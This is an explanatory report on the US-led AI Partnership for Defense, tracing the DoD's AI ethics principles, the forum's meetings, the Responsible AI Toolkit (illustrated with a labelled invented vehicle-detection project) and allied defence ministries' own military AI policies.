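# The AI Partnership for Defense and responsible military AI: what allied defence ministries shared and agreed

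## How the partnership began: the American principles and the first meeting, 2018 to 2020

The AI Partnership for Defense is an international forum in which defence ministries and armed forces compare how they adopt artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, opened it in September 2020 through its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office then responsible for bringing AI into the American forces. The 13 founding participants were the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Estonia, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel. Membership rose to 16 in May 2021, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum*. JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), still counted 16 members in its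 notice of the eleventh meeting (CDAO, 2025). JAIC (2020) described the partnership as a "recurring forum" for discussing policies, approaches and challenges, and announced no treaty, secretariat or procedure for binding decisions. Members can advise one another, but nothing published at the founding obliges any of them to adopt a rule, hand over data or open a system to inspection.

### How the Defense Innovation Board drafted the principles

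The ethical principles on the agenda of the first meeting originated in a dispute between DoD and Silicon Valley. In 2018 some 4,000 Google employees petitioned the company to leave Project Maven, a DoD effort to identify suspected militants with AI, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. According to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, DoD needed the industry's engineers and feared more refusals after this revolt, so Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board for ethical recommendations. The Board was an independent committee of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, formerly executive chairman of Google's parent company. It had broader reasons of its own, wanting democratic states to shape the norms of military AI before authoritarian ones did and hoping to repair DoD's weakened ties with universities and companies. The second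 aim fits Klare's explanation.

The Defense Innovation Board developed its principles over 15 months, from July 2018 to October 2019. Its *AI Principles* reports that more than 100 experts contributed and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. Roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford brought together AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control campaigners. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then scrutinised a draft to see whether it would work inside DoD, and the Board tested the principles in a table-top exercise and a classified session meant to expose their weak points.

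Foreign officials played a small and poorly documented part in this. In August 2018 DoD formed an informal working group on principles and ethics, which met 13 times and included about 25 DoD organisations and some international partners. The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* does not name the partner countries or record what their officials argued, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed the wording. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that the Board thought of allies mainly in terms of American leadership in forming international norms.

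Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, adopted the principles on 24 February 2020 for both combat and non-combat uses, and assigned JAIC to coordinate their implementation.

### What the five principles require

The U.S. Department of Defense kept the Board's five headings (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) but rewrote the sentences under them. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* replaces the Board's "should" with "will" and narrows the duty in several places.

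The first principle, "responsible", requires DoD personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The Board had assigned this responsibility first to the people who design, buy and test a system, then to the commanders and operators who use it in war, and after the fighting to anyone who broke the law and to the state. A commander who orders the use of an AI system therefore needs training and enough information about its behaviour to make an informed choice.

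The principle deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Board took the word from DoD's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and defended it with a statement that American diplomats had made at weapons talks in 2016. The diplomats had argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, because the right level depends on what the system does, how its operator controls it, whether civilians are near and what the mission is. That is a fair point, but it leaves the principle without a minimum level of human judgment. One army could require a person to approve every strike, another could let a person approve a whole operation in advance, and both could call their practice appropriate. DoD also dropped the Board's reference to responsibility for "outcomes".

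The equitable principle obliges DoD to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The Board had written "avoid" where DoD wrote "minimize", and had tied the duty to bias that harms people. For a developer, the principle means checking where the training data came from and whether the results treat some people unfairly. The Board worried mainly about DoD's own staff, for instance a promotion model that learns from biased personnel records. It avoided the word "fair" because DoD seeks an unfair advantage over the enemy in combat. The Board also wanted some deliberate bias, since a targeting system should favour combatants as targets and spare civilians. The principle sets no limit on how much unintended bias is tolerable and does not specify who measures it.

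Developers must make a system traceable by using auditable methods, data sources and documentation, so that the people concerned have an "appropriate understanding" of how it works. The Board suggested datasheets, which record how and when a set of data was collected and what it is suitable for, and logs of who used a system and for what purpose. The Board had asked for understanding among "technical experts", but DoD widened this to "relevant personnel", which can include commanders and operators. The adopted text sets no standard for how well they must understand a model that its own engineers may not fully understand. The Board advised requiring more explanation when lives are at stake and less, or none, when the stakes are low.

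Reliability is the most familiar of the five principles to military engineers. Each system needs explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service, though the principle sets no pass mark for the tests. A commander who uses the system for anything else loses the assurance that testing gave. Nobody had a complete method for such tests. The Board acknowledged that traditional techniques are insufficient for systems that keep learning after deployment, and that testing every interaction among several AI systems may be impossible.

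A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and someone or something can disengage it or switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways. Klare reports that some Board members thought the draft of this principle left too much to chance, so the final recommendation specified "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing escalatory behaviour. DoD then adopted a text that omitted the words "human or automated" and any mention of escalation. Developers must still build in a way to stop the system, but the principle does not specify whether a person must be able to do it, or how fast. The Board did not require every system to allow complete shutdown, since DoD already uses weapons that it cannot call back after a certain point.

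### The first meeting, 15 and 16 September 2020

JAIC had been holding smaller talks with like-minded countries for some time and found that they struggled with the same problems, according to Defense News' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021). The partnership combined those talks. Roughly 100 officials, about 20 of them American, joined the first meeting online, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. They spent the first day on ethical principles and military uses of AI and the second on implementation. JAIC aimed to hold three such meetings a year.

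Mark Beall, JAIC's chief of strategy and policy, said in Defense One's *France, Israel, S. Korea, Japan, Others Join Pentagon’s AI Partnership* that the participants were like-minded democracies and the ones "furthest along and most interested in working with the JAIC". They had therefore partly selected themselves. JAIC had been in touch with 40 to 50 friendly countries, and a dozen attended. Six were NATO members, three were US treaty allies in Asia and the Pacific, and the other three, Israel, Finland and Sweden, had no mutual defence treaty with the United States at the time.

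JAIC's statement after the meeting contains far more aims than commitments, and lists no undertaking by any delegation. JAIC reported that the delegates had shared lessons and discussed how to define principles and build them into the development of AI. It promised that the partnership would serve as a marketplace for policy ideas, and it expected another meeting early in 2021 and more members within a year. It described the larger purposes more tentatively, saying the forum had "a goal of creating potential frameworks" and tools for sharing data across borders, developing systems together and improving interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. Stephanie Culberson, JAIC's head of international AI policy, came closest to a pledge when she said that the partners "can commit to" responsible AI in defence, though this describes something they might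 do.

Culberson told Defense One that the goal was "not to talk them into adopting ours at all" but to show the other participants how the United States had arrived at its principles. Beall wanted allies to adopt their own and said that many were already working on them. In Harper's *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold*, Alka Patel, who led JAIC's ethics team, said that some participants already had principles. She may have meant national or draft principles, because Stanley-Lockman found in August 2021 that the United States was the only country to have adopted ethical principles for defence.

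This restraint was probably wise with governments that have their own laws and voters, but the hosts also had hopes that required allies to trust each other's systems, which separately written principles do not guarantee. Culberson said that countries which might go to war beside the United States had to take safety and responsible AI "very seriously". Beall told Breaking Defense that his personal goal was a framework for pooling data and working together on powerful algorithms. Stanley-Lockman warns that if coalition partners believe each other's systems rest on different legal and ethical assumptions, their forces may be unable to operate together. Patel, who seems to have seen this gap, thought the next question was whether the partners could agree on specific tools or processes.

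### Was the forum about China and Russia?

Both critics and supporters saw the partnership as a move against China and Russia. Trabucco, in *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*, wrote in October 2020 that the United States had created it to keep a competitive advantage over the two countries in military AI. Beall denied this to Breaking Defense: "It’s not about countering anybody." Beall described the forum as a gathering of like-minded countries and said the Americans would welcome competitors adopting responsible AI.

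The public record of the meeting gives Beall some support. The published agenda covered principles, uses and implementation, and did not mention either rival.

Esper's announcement the week before is harder to reconcile with the denial. In *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, he told the audience that the United States had to stay ahead of "near-peer rivals – namely China and Russia". He described Russian drones and artillery in Ukraine and Chinese surveillance of the Uyghurs, then presented the partnership as part of "shaping new international norms". JAIC also said that a coalition of AI-ready militaries could deter "shared threats". Outside experts, too, judged the plan in terms of this rivalry. In Defense One's *New Pentagon Initiative Aims to Help Allies, Contractors Work Together on AI* (2020), Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New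 American Security praised it as a way to shape global norms in an era of strategic competition, while Peter Singer of the New America Foundation argued that the United States needed a compelling vision of AI to compete with China's.

Beall's reply describes the meeting fairly well but the policy behind it poorly. DoD wanted such a forum in large part because of rivalry, even if the delegates spent their two days on other things. Beall's openness also had limits, since he did not expect China or Russia to join any time soon.

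Trabucco broadly welcomed the partnership but had practical doubts. DoD had published few details of how it would work. More than half of the partners were European, and European data rules might obstruct the sharing the Americans hoped for, perhaps enough to require special agreements. Germany and the Netherlands were missing. Trabucco took Germany's absence as a sign of real disagreement, since Germany was more reluctant than France to embrace military AI. Beall simply expected more countries to come to later meetings.

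Trabucco's last doubt was about the partnership's purpose. The first meeting had produced a list of shared values but no strategy. Trabucco accepted that this left members room to deal with problems as they arose, but thought the partnership would eventually need "a vision more concrete than just ethical values".

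## What the meetings covered and how principles became tools, 2021 to 2025

After the first meeting, the delegates mostly discussed the practical work of bringing AI into a defence ministry, such as sorting data, training staff and buying software. They had met eleven times by June 2025, about twice a year, although JAIC had aimed for three meetings a year. Web searches turn up no public notice of the sixth or eighth meeting, or of any after June 2025.

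| Meeting | Date | Host | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | January 2021 | JAIC | Data readiness |
| 3rd | 26–27 May 2021 | JAIC | Workforce |
| 4th | 20–21 October 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence | Governance |
| 5th | 2–3 March 2022 | Canada, with JAIC | Work with industry and academia |
| 6th | Between March 2022 and June 2023 | No notice found | Unknown |
| 7th | 7–8 June 2023 | Norway and CDAO | Data quality |
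| 8th | Between June 2023 and April 2024 | No notice found | Unknown |
| 9th | 10–11 April 2024 | CDAO | Acquisition and partnerships |
| 10th | 28 October 2024 | CDAO (first in person) | Responsible AI implementation |
| 11th | 25 June 2025 | CDAO | Use cases |

### How much of this was about ethics

Ethics was the main theme at two of the nine meetings with a public agenda, the first and the tenth, which took place four years apart. At the second meeting, delegates still discussed responsible use and safety but concentrated on data, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation*. Of the other meetings, the fourth came closest to ethics, because delegates considered standards, regulation and risk management as ways to give assurance about AI. At the seventh, CDAO listed data ethics as a topic alongside data labelling and data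 quality frameworks. CDAO (2024) included command and control among the forum's past topics in its notice of the ninth meeting but had not listed it after the seventh, so the eighth may have dealt with that subject, though this is only a guess.

JAIC's Stephanie Culberson had deliberately chosen this order of work. Culberson told C4ISRNET after the second meeting that ministries first needed "building blocks" and that most of them handled their data badly. The order also made sense for ethics, because DoD's equitable and traceable principles require checking data for bias and tracing how a system reached its result. A ministry that does not know where its data came from would struggle to do either.

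The membership grew only once. Culberson said early in 2021 that members planned to set admission standards before expanding, and in May they admitted Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore. The announcement, JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021), gives no admission criteria. Germany joined eight months after the first meeting, which counts against Trabucco's reading of its initial absence as a sign of real disagreement and fits Mark Beall's simpler expectation that more countries would join later.

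Officials described the purpose of the talks differently. In 2020 Culberson had denied trying to persuade other countries to adopt the American principles, but by May 2021 he was saying that interoperability required "in particular, a shared ethical framework". In October 2021 Steve Meers, who headed the AI centre at Britain's defence laboratory, told the UK Ministry of Defence that the partnership helped to ensure that its members "are all clear and agree on the responsible application of AI". JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, took a looser view of the same meeting. In JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue*, he said that there was "not one size fits all" and that each country should listen to the others and apply what it heard to its own solution. Groen's account fits the record better, since neither host announced any agreement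 among the 16 delegations.

The fifth meeting returned to the distance between armed forces and the companies that build AI, the problem that had led to the American principles. Delegates compared ways to form trusted partnerships with industry and universities and worked through scenarios on the subject, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022). By the eleventh meeting, delegates were discussing prototypes and "mission autonomy", and CDAO mentioned AI ethics only in its list of the forum's general topics.

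Almost all of this comes from the hosts' own press offices, whose notices list subjects and quote senior officials but do not record who disagreed or what anyone decided. The notice of the ninth meeting shows why such texts are weak evidence. It is dated 4 April 2024, six days before the meeting opened, yet it describes the event in the past tense and quotes the opening and closing remarks. Either the date is wrong or CDAO wrote the notice before the meeting took place.

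In 2025 DoD also moved the host office, CDAO, from reporting directly to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the move could bury the department's AI work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it let the office act much faster. No public source links the move to the absence of later meeting notices.

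### From six tenets to 64 lines of effort

While the delegates compared experiences, DoD was turning its own principles into procedures. On 26 May 2021, the day the third meeting opened, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed a memorandum setting out six tenets for Responsible AI, a term DoD officially redefined in January 2026. Hicks told the department to set up governance for AI and to use training and testing to earn the trust of the troops who would use it. She also told officials to build ethical checks into how DoD develops and buys systems, and into the formal requirements it writes for them. The last two tenets concerned a wider network of outside partners and a trained workforce.

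In the ecosystem tenet, Hicks called for better cooperation with allies and for DoD to advance global norms based on shared values. This gave American officials a reason to take their methods abroad, without giving allied officials a role in writing them.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Hicks signed in June 2022, divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort, each a task with an office responsible for it. Teams across DoD and the armed services owned the tasks, and CDAO's Responsible AI division coordinated them. The Pathway mattered because it assigned work that the principles had left open, such as producing tests for AI systems.

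CDAO released its main product, the Responsible AI Toolkit, on 14 November 2023. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) describes it as a key deliverable of the Pathway. The toolkit is a website with a long series of questions that follow a project from first idea to retirement, and a searchable list of more than 70 tools that help a team answer them. Most of the tools were open-source software from industry. CDAO drew the questions from earlier guidelines by the Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's office for commercial technology, and from civilian standards, including the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

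In December 2024 CDAO added a version for generative AI, which produces text or images. The new version kept most of the original structure and added 33 tools and a prescreening guide to help teams decide whether generative AI suits their problem, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

### An illustration: finding vehicles in aerial images

The following project and its figures are invented, but the questions come from CDAO. An air force wants software that draws a box around every vehicle in aerial photographs, so that analysts no longer have to search each picture by eye.

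**Intake.** The team looks up lessons from similar projects and lists the laws and policies that apply. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* also requires the team to identify a senior owner accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks, define the intended use and decide how much direct human control the system needs. For example, the team might write that the software will count vehicles, an analyst will confirm every box and nobody will use the results to select targets. Those answers become the first record. The last question is whether the team has "the appropriate approvals to proceed", and CDAO leaves it to each organisation to know whose approval is needed.

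**Ideation.** The team turns the need into specifications, such as the smallest vehicle the software must find and the weather it must work in. It also estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* includes a question on whether the team has considered effects on "other nations, allies, and partners". The main record at this stage is a list of "statements of concern", short descriptions of risks or opportunities that the team tracks for the rest of the project. One might read, "The software will miss vehicles in snow, because most of the training photographs show desert." The team gives each statement a priority, a remedy and a way to measure whether the remedy works.

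CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* include a more serious one, that users will reuse and adapt the system. A map of lorries can become a list of targets without any change to the software. CDAO suggests appointing people to watch how others use the system and assessing each adaptation for risk. That could catch the change if those people have the standing to object. The team also has to describe its talks with the authorising official, who decides whether to grant the "authority to operate" that the software needs before it can run.

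**Assessment.** Next the team examines its data. It records how people collected and labelled the photographs, whether some kinds of vehicle are too rare in them and whether they have become out of date, and enters the answers on a "data card" that stays with the data. It must also decide which mistakes matter most, a question that CDAO puts in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's boxes that really contain a vehicle, and recall is the share of the real vehicles that it finds:

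precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes drawn

recall = correct boxes ÷ all vehicles present

In a set of photographs showing 100 vehicles, software on a cautious setting might draw 80 boxes, 76 of them correct. Its precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is then 95%, and its recall, the share of vehicles it finds, is 76%. On a looser setting it might draw 130 boxes and get 94 right, which raises recall to 94% but lowers precision to about 72%. An analyst searching for a lost convoy would probably prefer the looser setting and discard the false alarms. If the software is used to choose targets, however, the 36 false boxes could be farm buildings. The team has to choose the setting itself, and then decide whether AI is suitable for the job at all.

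During development or purchase, engineers build in the means to monitor the system. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* uses an object-detection project to show how to apply the governable principle. To help a system avoid unintended consequences, CDAO suggests software that estimates its own competence. One method attaches a measure of uncertainty to each box the system draws around an object. Another recognises pictures unlike those in the training data, so that an unfamiliar scene, such as a snowfield, goes to an analyst with a warning. CDAO accepts that such software covers only part of the principle.

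**Testing.** Testers try the parts separately, then the whole system. CDAO wants them to check it against natural disturbances, deliberate attack, changes in the data over time, human error and malicious use. For the vehicle finder, an attack might be a pattern painted on a lorry's roof to hide the lorry from the software. The team updates the risk assessment and the statements of concern with the results, and confirms that it has the necessary security approvals.

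**Deployment and use.** Operators test the software on the hardware they will use, and the team trains them in its limits and common errors. CDAO also has the team set up incident reporting, audits, and dashboards that let senior leaders follow the project, and consider what protection whistleblowers will have. Once the system is in service, the remaining tasks in CDAO's *Executive Summary* of the seven stages are to monitor and retrain it, plan its retirement, and record what the team learned.

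At the end, the team can export its answers as a file, so a reviewer can see which risks the team noticed and what it did about them. This is an improvement over a principle with no procedure. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, explain that each question also comes with a set of roles, including one "accountable" person who gives final approval, so the vehicle project would have a named person to answer for each decision.

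The weakness is the standard this person applies. CDAO marks the most important questions as "gates", which a team should settle before it moves to the next stage, but in some cases the team must choose its own measure and pass mark. One team could demand 95% precision and another accept 70%, and both could report that they had passed. CDAO argues that only the project's experts know what is appropriate for their case. It is right that using a single figure for every case would be foolish, but this leaves "appropriate" undefined, as DoD did in the first of its principles.

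A team can also ignore the toolkit, which CDAO described as voluntary and without legal or policy authority of its own. A later CDAO page describes it as a "self-evaluation resource". Its strongest link to a binding rule is through DoD's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires projects to show that they have plans to ensure consistency with the principles and the Pathway. A weapons team may use the toolkit as evidence that it has such plans. The vehicle finder would probably fall outside the directive as long as it only helped analysts count vehicles.

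### What reached the allies

American procedure reached other countries most clearly through NATO. Matthew Johnson, DoD's head of Responsible AI, said in October 2024 that DoD and NATO had jointly developed a version of the toolkit that fits NATO's principles of responsible use and its description of a system's life cycle. Johnson told Breaking Defense that NATO's version is not public (*Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*), so outsiders cannot check whether it sets firmer pass marks than the American one or whether any NATO country has used it.

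There is not enough evidence to credit this version to the partnership. When Johnson spoke, 11 of the 16 members belonged to NATO, and the other five were Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Johnson and Hanna's slides, dated February 2024, list South Korea separately as a country with which DoD was "developing collaborations" over the toolkit. Some of the slides are marked as cleared for release to the United States and South Korea, which suggests that Korean officials were a likely audience. Johnson also mentioned work with "other allies and partners" in October but gave no details. Any ministry could read the original toolkit, because CDAO had published it online from the start.

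The partnership itself took up the subject at its tenth meeting. Delegates met at a hotel in Reston, Virginia, for panel discussions and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario instead of acting it out. CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) reports that the confidential setting encouraged candour about how to implement Responsible AI. This is plausible, since officials are unlikely to describe their failed projects in public. But because the scenarios and conclusions are also confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether two delegations given the same case would have made the same decision.

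Johnson hoped that shared procedures would eventually save allies from repeating each other's tests. If one country certified a model through a process aligned with the American one, DoD might not have to run its own tests. That would greatly help forces that want to connect their systems quickly in a combined operation. But an American commander who receives the vehicle finder from an ally would have to know what precision the ally demanded, on which photographs, and for what use, so a common list of questions is not enough. The public toolkit gives the two countries a place to record those answers but does not require them to agree on any of them.

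Radha Plumb, then the head of CDAO, told the delegates in Reston that the forum was "a practical partnership to make real the transformational promise of AI". Public records show that the meetings took place, three countries joined, and delegates worked through exercises on Responsible AI, which gives modest support to the word "practical". The records do not identify a system that a member changed, a test that two members recognise or a procedure that a ministry adopted because of the forum. Culberson had set a more measurable aim in 2021, when she hoped to have, within two years, a way of assessing whether members were ready for AI, but none of the published notices mentions one.

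## What member states wrote for themselves, 2019 to 2026

The partnership's discussions stayed private, but several members published their own guidance on military AI, some of it before the partnership existed. In August 2021 Stanley-Lockman compared the public documents of six American allies, all members, and placed the countries in three groups. France and Australia had "articulated" views, Britain and Canada "emerging" ones, and the Netherlands and Germany "nascent" ones. The groups reflect how much each country had published, not whether its government had set binding rules for its forces.

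Stanley-Lockman's comparison table puts the five American principles beside their nearest equivalents in the allies' documents and adds rows for sovereign control, law and feedback from society. Stanley-Lockman found wide agreement on obeying existing law, keeping humans central and dealing with ethical risks from the design stage, but the documents were very different in kind. The Canadian entries come from a 2017 framework for judging technologies that enhance soldiers, the Dutch ones from a research agency's list of national security risks, and the British ones from an introductory guide for contractors. Germany has no column because its main document was a white paper by Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute about a future combat aircraft. The first five rows also take their headings from the American list, so the table is more useful for finding similarities to that list than for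 identifying each ally's own priorities.

The study omits Japan and South Korea because neither had published its views. It also has no national sections on Israel, Singapore or the five Nordic and Baltic members, so it covers seven of the 16 members, counting the United States. Its finding of broad agreement is reasonable for those seven but cannot be extended to the whole partnership. It may even slightly overstate agreement among the seven, because a ministry has less reason to publish an unpopular position.

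### France and Australia: the two fullest early approaches

France published a military AI strategy in September 2019, five months before DoD adopted its principles. Its central idea is "controlled AI", in the sense of *maîtrise*, or mastery of the technology, rather than a person's control over a weapon. During design, the ministry assesses how critical each of a system's functions is, and it requires more safety, security and explainability for more critical functions before approving the system. Engineers must also record the algorithms, data and configuration they used so that someone can later trace a malfunction. According to Stanley-Lockman, the strategy does little to explain how the ministry would validate a system that changes in service or meets untested conditions.

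DoD asks for similar records under its traceable principle, but France also wanted records and audits to protect its national sovereignty. It refused to be "dependent on technologies over which it has no control", and had both China and the United States in mind.

The French ministry's ethics committee, which began work in 2020, is advisory. Its first two opinions dealt with enhanced soldiers and autonomous weapons, and it left decision-support software outside its scope. French army doctrine lets a soldier kill "at the risk of his life", and officers have debated whether someone who fights from a safe distance still meets that condition. The American principles do not address this question, which Stanley-Lockman warns could divide a coalition if the richer allies send AI and the others send troops.

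Australia started in 2020, when its defence department's research arm published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, based on a single workshop with officials, academics, companies and civil society. The paper recommends five "facets" of ethical AI (responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability), but only as topics to consider. It is useful mainly for its three tools, which are forms for engineers.

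A team begins with a checklist, describing the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how operators will work with it and how to guard against misuse. It then fills in a risk matrix, a spreadsheet that lists each ethical issue with the planned action, a timeline and the person responsible. For high-risk projects and major weapons, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The plan shows officials early on how the contractor intends to meet its legal and ethical duties, and it can feed into the legal review that many states must carry out on new weapons. Stanley-Lockman counted this link between assessing risks and checking that the contractor had dealt with them among the most concrete practices any ally had developed.

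In the matrix, the team estimates the risk that an unaddressed issue poses "to the project objectives", so a harm to outsiders that would not disrupt the project could score low. The contractor's plan might catch the worst of these cases, but only in projects already classed as high-risk.

At least one company, the small Australian firm Athena AI, used the method. It built software that recognises hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack, and warns the user when it is less sure of a classification. The company designed the software alongside a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The method was not government policy, and in 2021 the Australian Department of Defence was still reviewing and trialling the tools. In March 2026 the department published an official text, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which covers every stage of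 a system's life. Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) describes it as a statement of the armed forces' obligations in using AI.

### The official texts of Singapore, Britain, Canada and Japan

Singapore had preliminary principles by March 2021, two months before it joined the partnership. *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2021) lists them as responsible, safe, reliable and robust. In 2025 Singapore explained them to the United Nations in wording close to that of the American principles, including "well-defined intended uses" and a duty to "minimise unintended bias". It also made developers and users "responsible for the outcomes" of AI systems, whereas DoD had cut the word "outcomes" from its own first principle.

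The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) set out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry wrote them with a civilian government unit, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). Human-centricity has no direct American counterpart. It requires a team to assess a system's effects on all the people affected, and the ministry later specified that these include the "targets of military action".

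In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) gave the principles force. Rules worded with "must" are compulsory for the ministry's staff, and those with "should" are recommendations. Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. A team rates every use of AI by the likelihood and impact of ethical harm. Minor and moderate risks stay within the branch, major ones go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to that senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

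This is far stricter than the voluntary American toolkit, but it has two weaknesses. The rating should reflect the risk that remains once the planned safeguards are working, so a team that overestimates its safeguards can keep a dangerous project at a low level of approval. The ministry also describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools the directive depends on were unfinished. It lets teams depart from rules they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk.

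Canada has promised AI principles but has not written them. *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) says that most organisations with AI principles have failed to explain how to apply them. The department plans to have a new AI centre draft principles, a risk framework and working practices together. It has already set one rule, that uses involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop".

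Defense Minister Nakatani announced Japan's guidance on 6 June 2025, the day it was published (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025) covers equipment only until development ends. Officials first determine whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive power. If it does not, the project office does its own assessment. If it does, lawyers and policy officials review the concept before work starts, and they cancel the project if the weapon could not comply with international law or would use lethal force entirely without human involvement. A weapon that passes then undergoes technical reviews at several milestones against seven requirements, including fairness, reliability and clear human responsibility.

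The possibility of cancellation sets Japan apart from Britain. The UK Ministry of Defence declines to list unacceptable systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does its job. It expects engineers to be able to make most concepts acceptable. Japan's test is clearer, but the people applying it work for the ministry that wants the equipment. The Japan Times identified objectivity as a key challenge for this reason, and said the reviews also depend on how much proprietary data companies agree to disclose.

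| Member and text | Principles | Binding force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, military AI strategy (2019) | Trustworthy, controlled and responsible AI | Ministry guidelines | The ministry validates systems; an ethics committee advises |
| Australia, *Method* (2020) | Responsibility, governance, trust, law, traceability | Advisory | Project teams; officials see contractors' plans for high-risk work |
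| Singapore, guiding principles (2021) | Responsible, safe, reliable, robust | National principles, at first preliminary | Developers and users answer for outcomes |
| Britain, policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability | Compulsory for ministry staff where worded "must" | Responsible AI officers, senior officials and occasionally ministers |
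| Canada, AI strategy (2024) | Ethical, inclusive, legal, safe and trusted AI; detailed principles promised | Strategy, alongside civilian federal rules | A new AI centre is to design the process; outside review bodies give guidance |
| Japan, guideline (2025) | A legal and policy test, then seven technical requirements | Guideline that project offices should follow | Ministry reviewers for high-risk systems, project offices for the rest |

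The principles in the second column have much in common, but the differences in the last two columns could lead ministries to treat the same software differently. The British directive covers the invented vehicle finder, which marks vehicles in aerial photographs for an analyst, because it gives object detection for surveillance as an example. The software would therefore need a risk rating and the attention of a responsible officer. Japan would probably class it as low-risk and leave the project office to assess itself, since the software has no direct effect on a weapon. Japan could do the same even if the analyst later passed the marked vehicles to people choosing targets.

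### Britain's safeguards and its ambitions

Even Britain's system, the strictest of these, has critics at home. Cole and Wilkinson argue in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that Britain is investing in military AI faster than it is managing the risks. The government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 it gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data to train its systems, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry carries out its policy. They cite as a warning an American strike on a school in Iran, in which an algorithm reportedly picked the target, the data were allegedly out of date and human oversight failed to catch the error.

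The ministry's directive partly addresses testing. It already requires teams to set performance targets and show that a system meets them, with greater confidence required where failure would be more dangerous.

The complaint about openness is harder to answer, because the second part of the directive, which contains the method for assessing ethical risk, is not public. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry has appointed its responsible officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the Army and the agency that builds submarines were among the first to put the directive into practice. Outsiders can therefore see that someone is in charge, but they cannot judge how strictly that person rates a project.

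### Sovereign control over suppliers

Suppose an American company offers the vehicle finder to France and Britain for use in a weapon but keeps its training photographs secret. France counts weapons among the critical applications it must be able to audit. Without the photographs, French engineers could not trace why the software mistakes a farm building for a lorry, so the system would be "uncontrolled" in the French sense however well it performed in trials.

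Britain leaves more room for a deal. Its directive also requires a record of where training data came from, and the responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. But if there are good reasons to withhold information, such as intellectual property, a team can look for other ways to understand the system well enough. The ministry accepts that a machine-learning system's individual decisions may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish how well the system works and how risky it is. Strong test results might therefore be enough for the sale to go ahead in Britain but not in France.

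The British rule is weaker for AI that Britain shares with a partner than for AI it receives. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy. A country would give its allies more reason to trust it if it applied the same standard in both cases.

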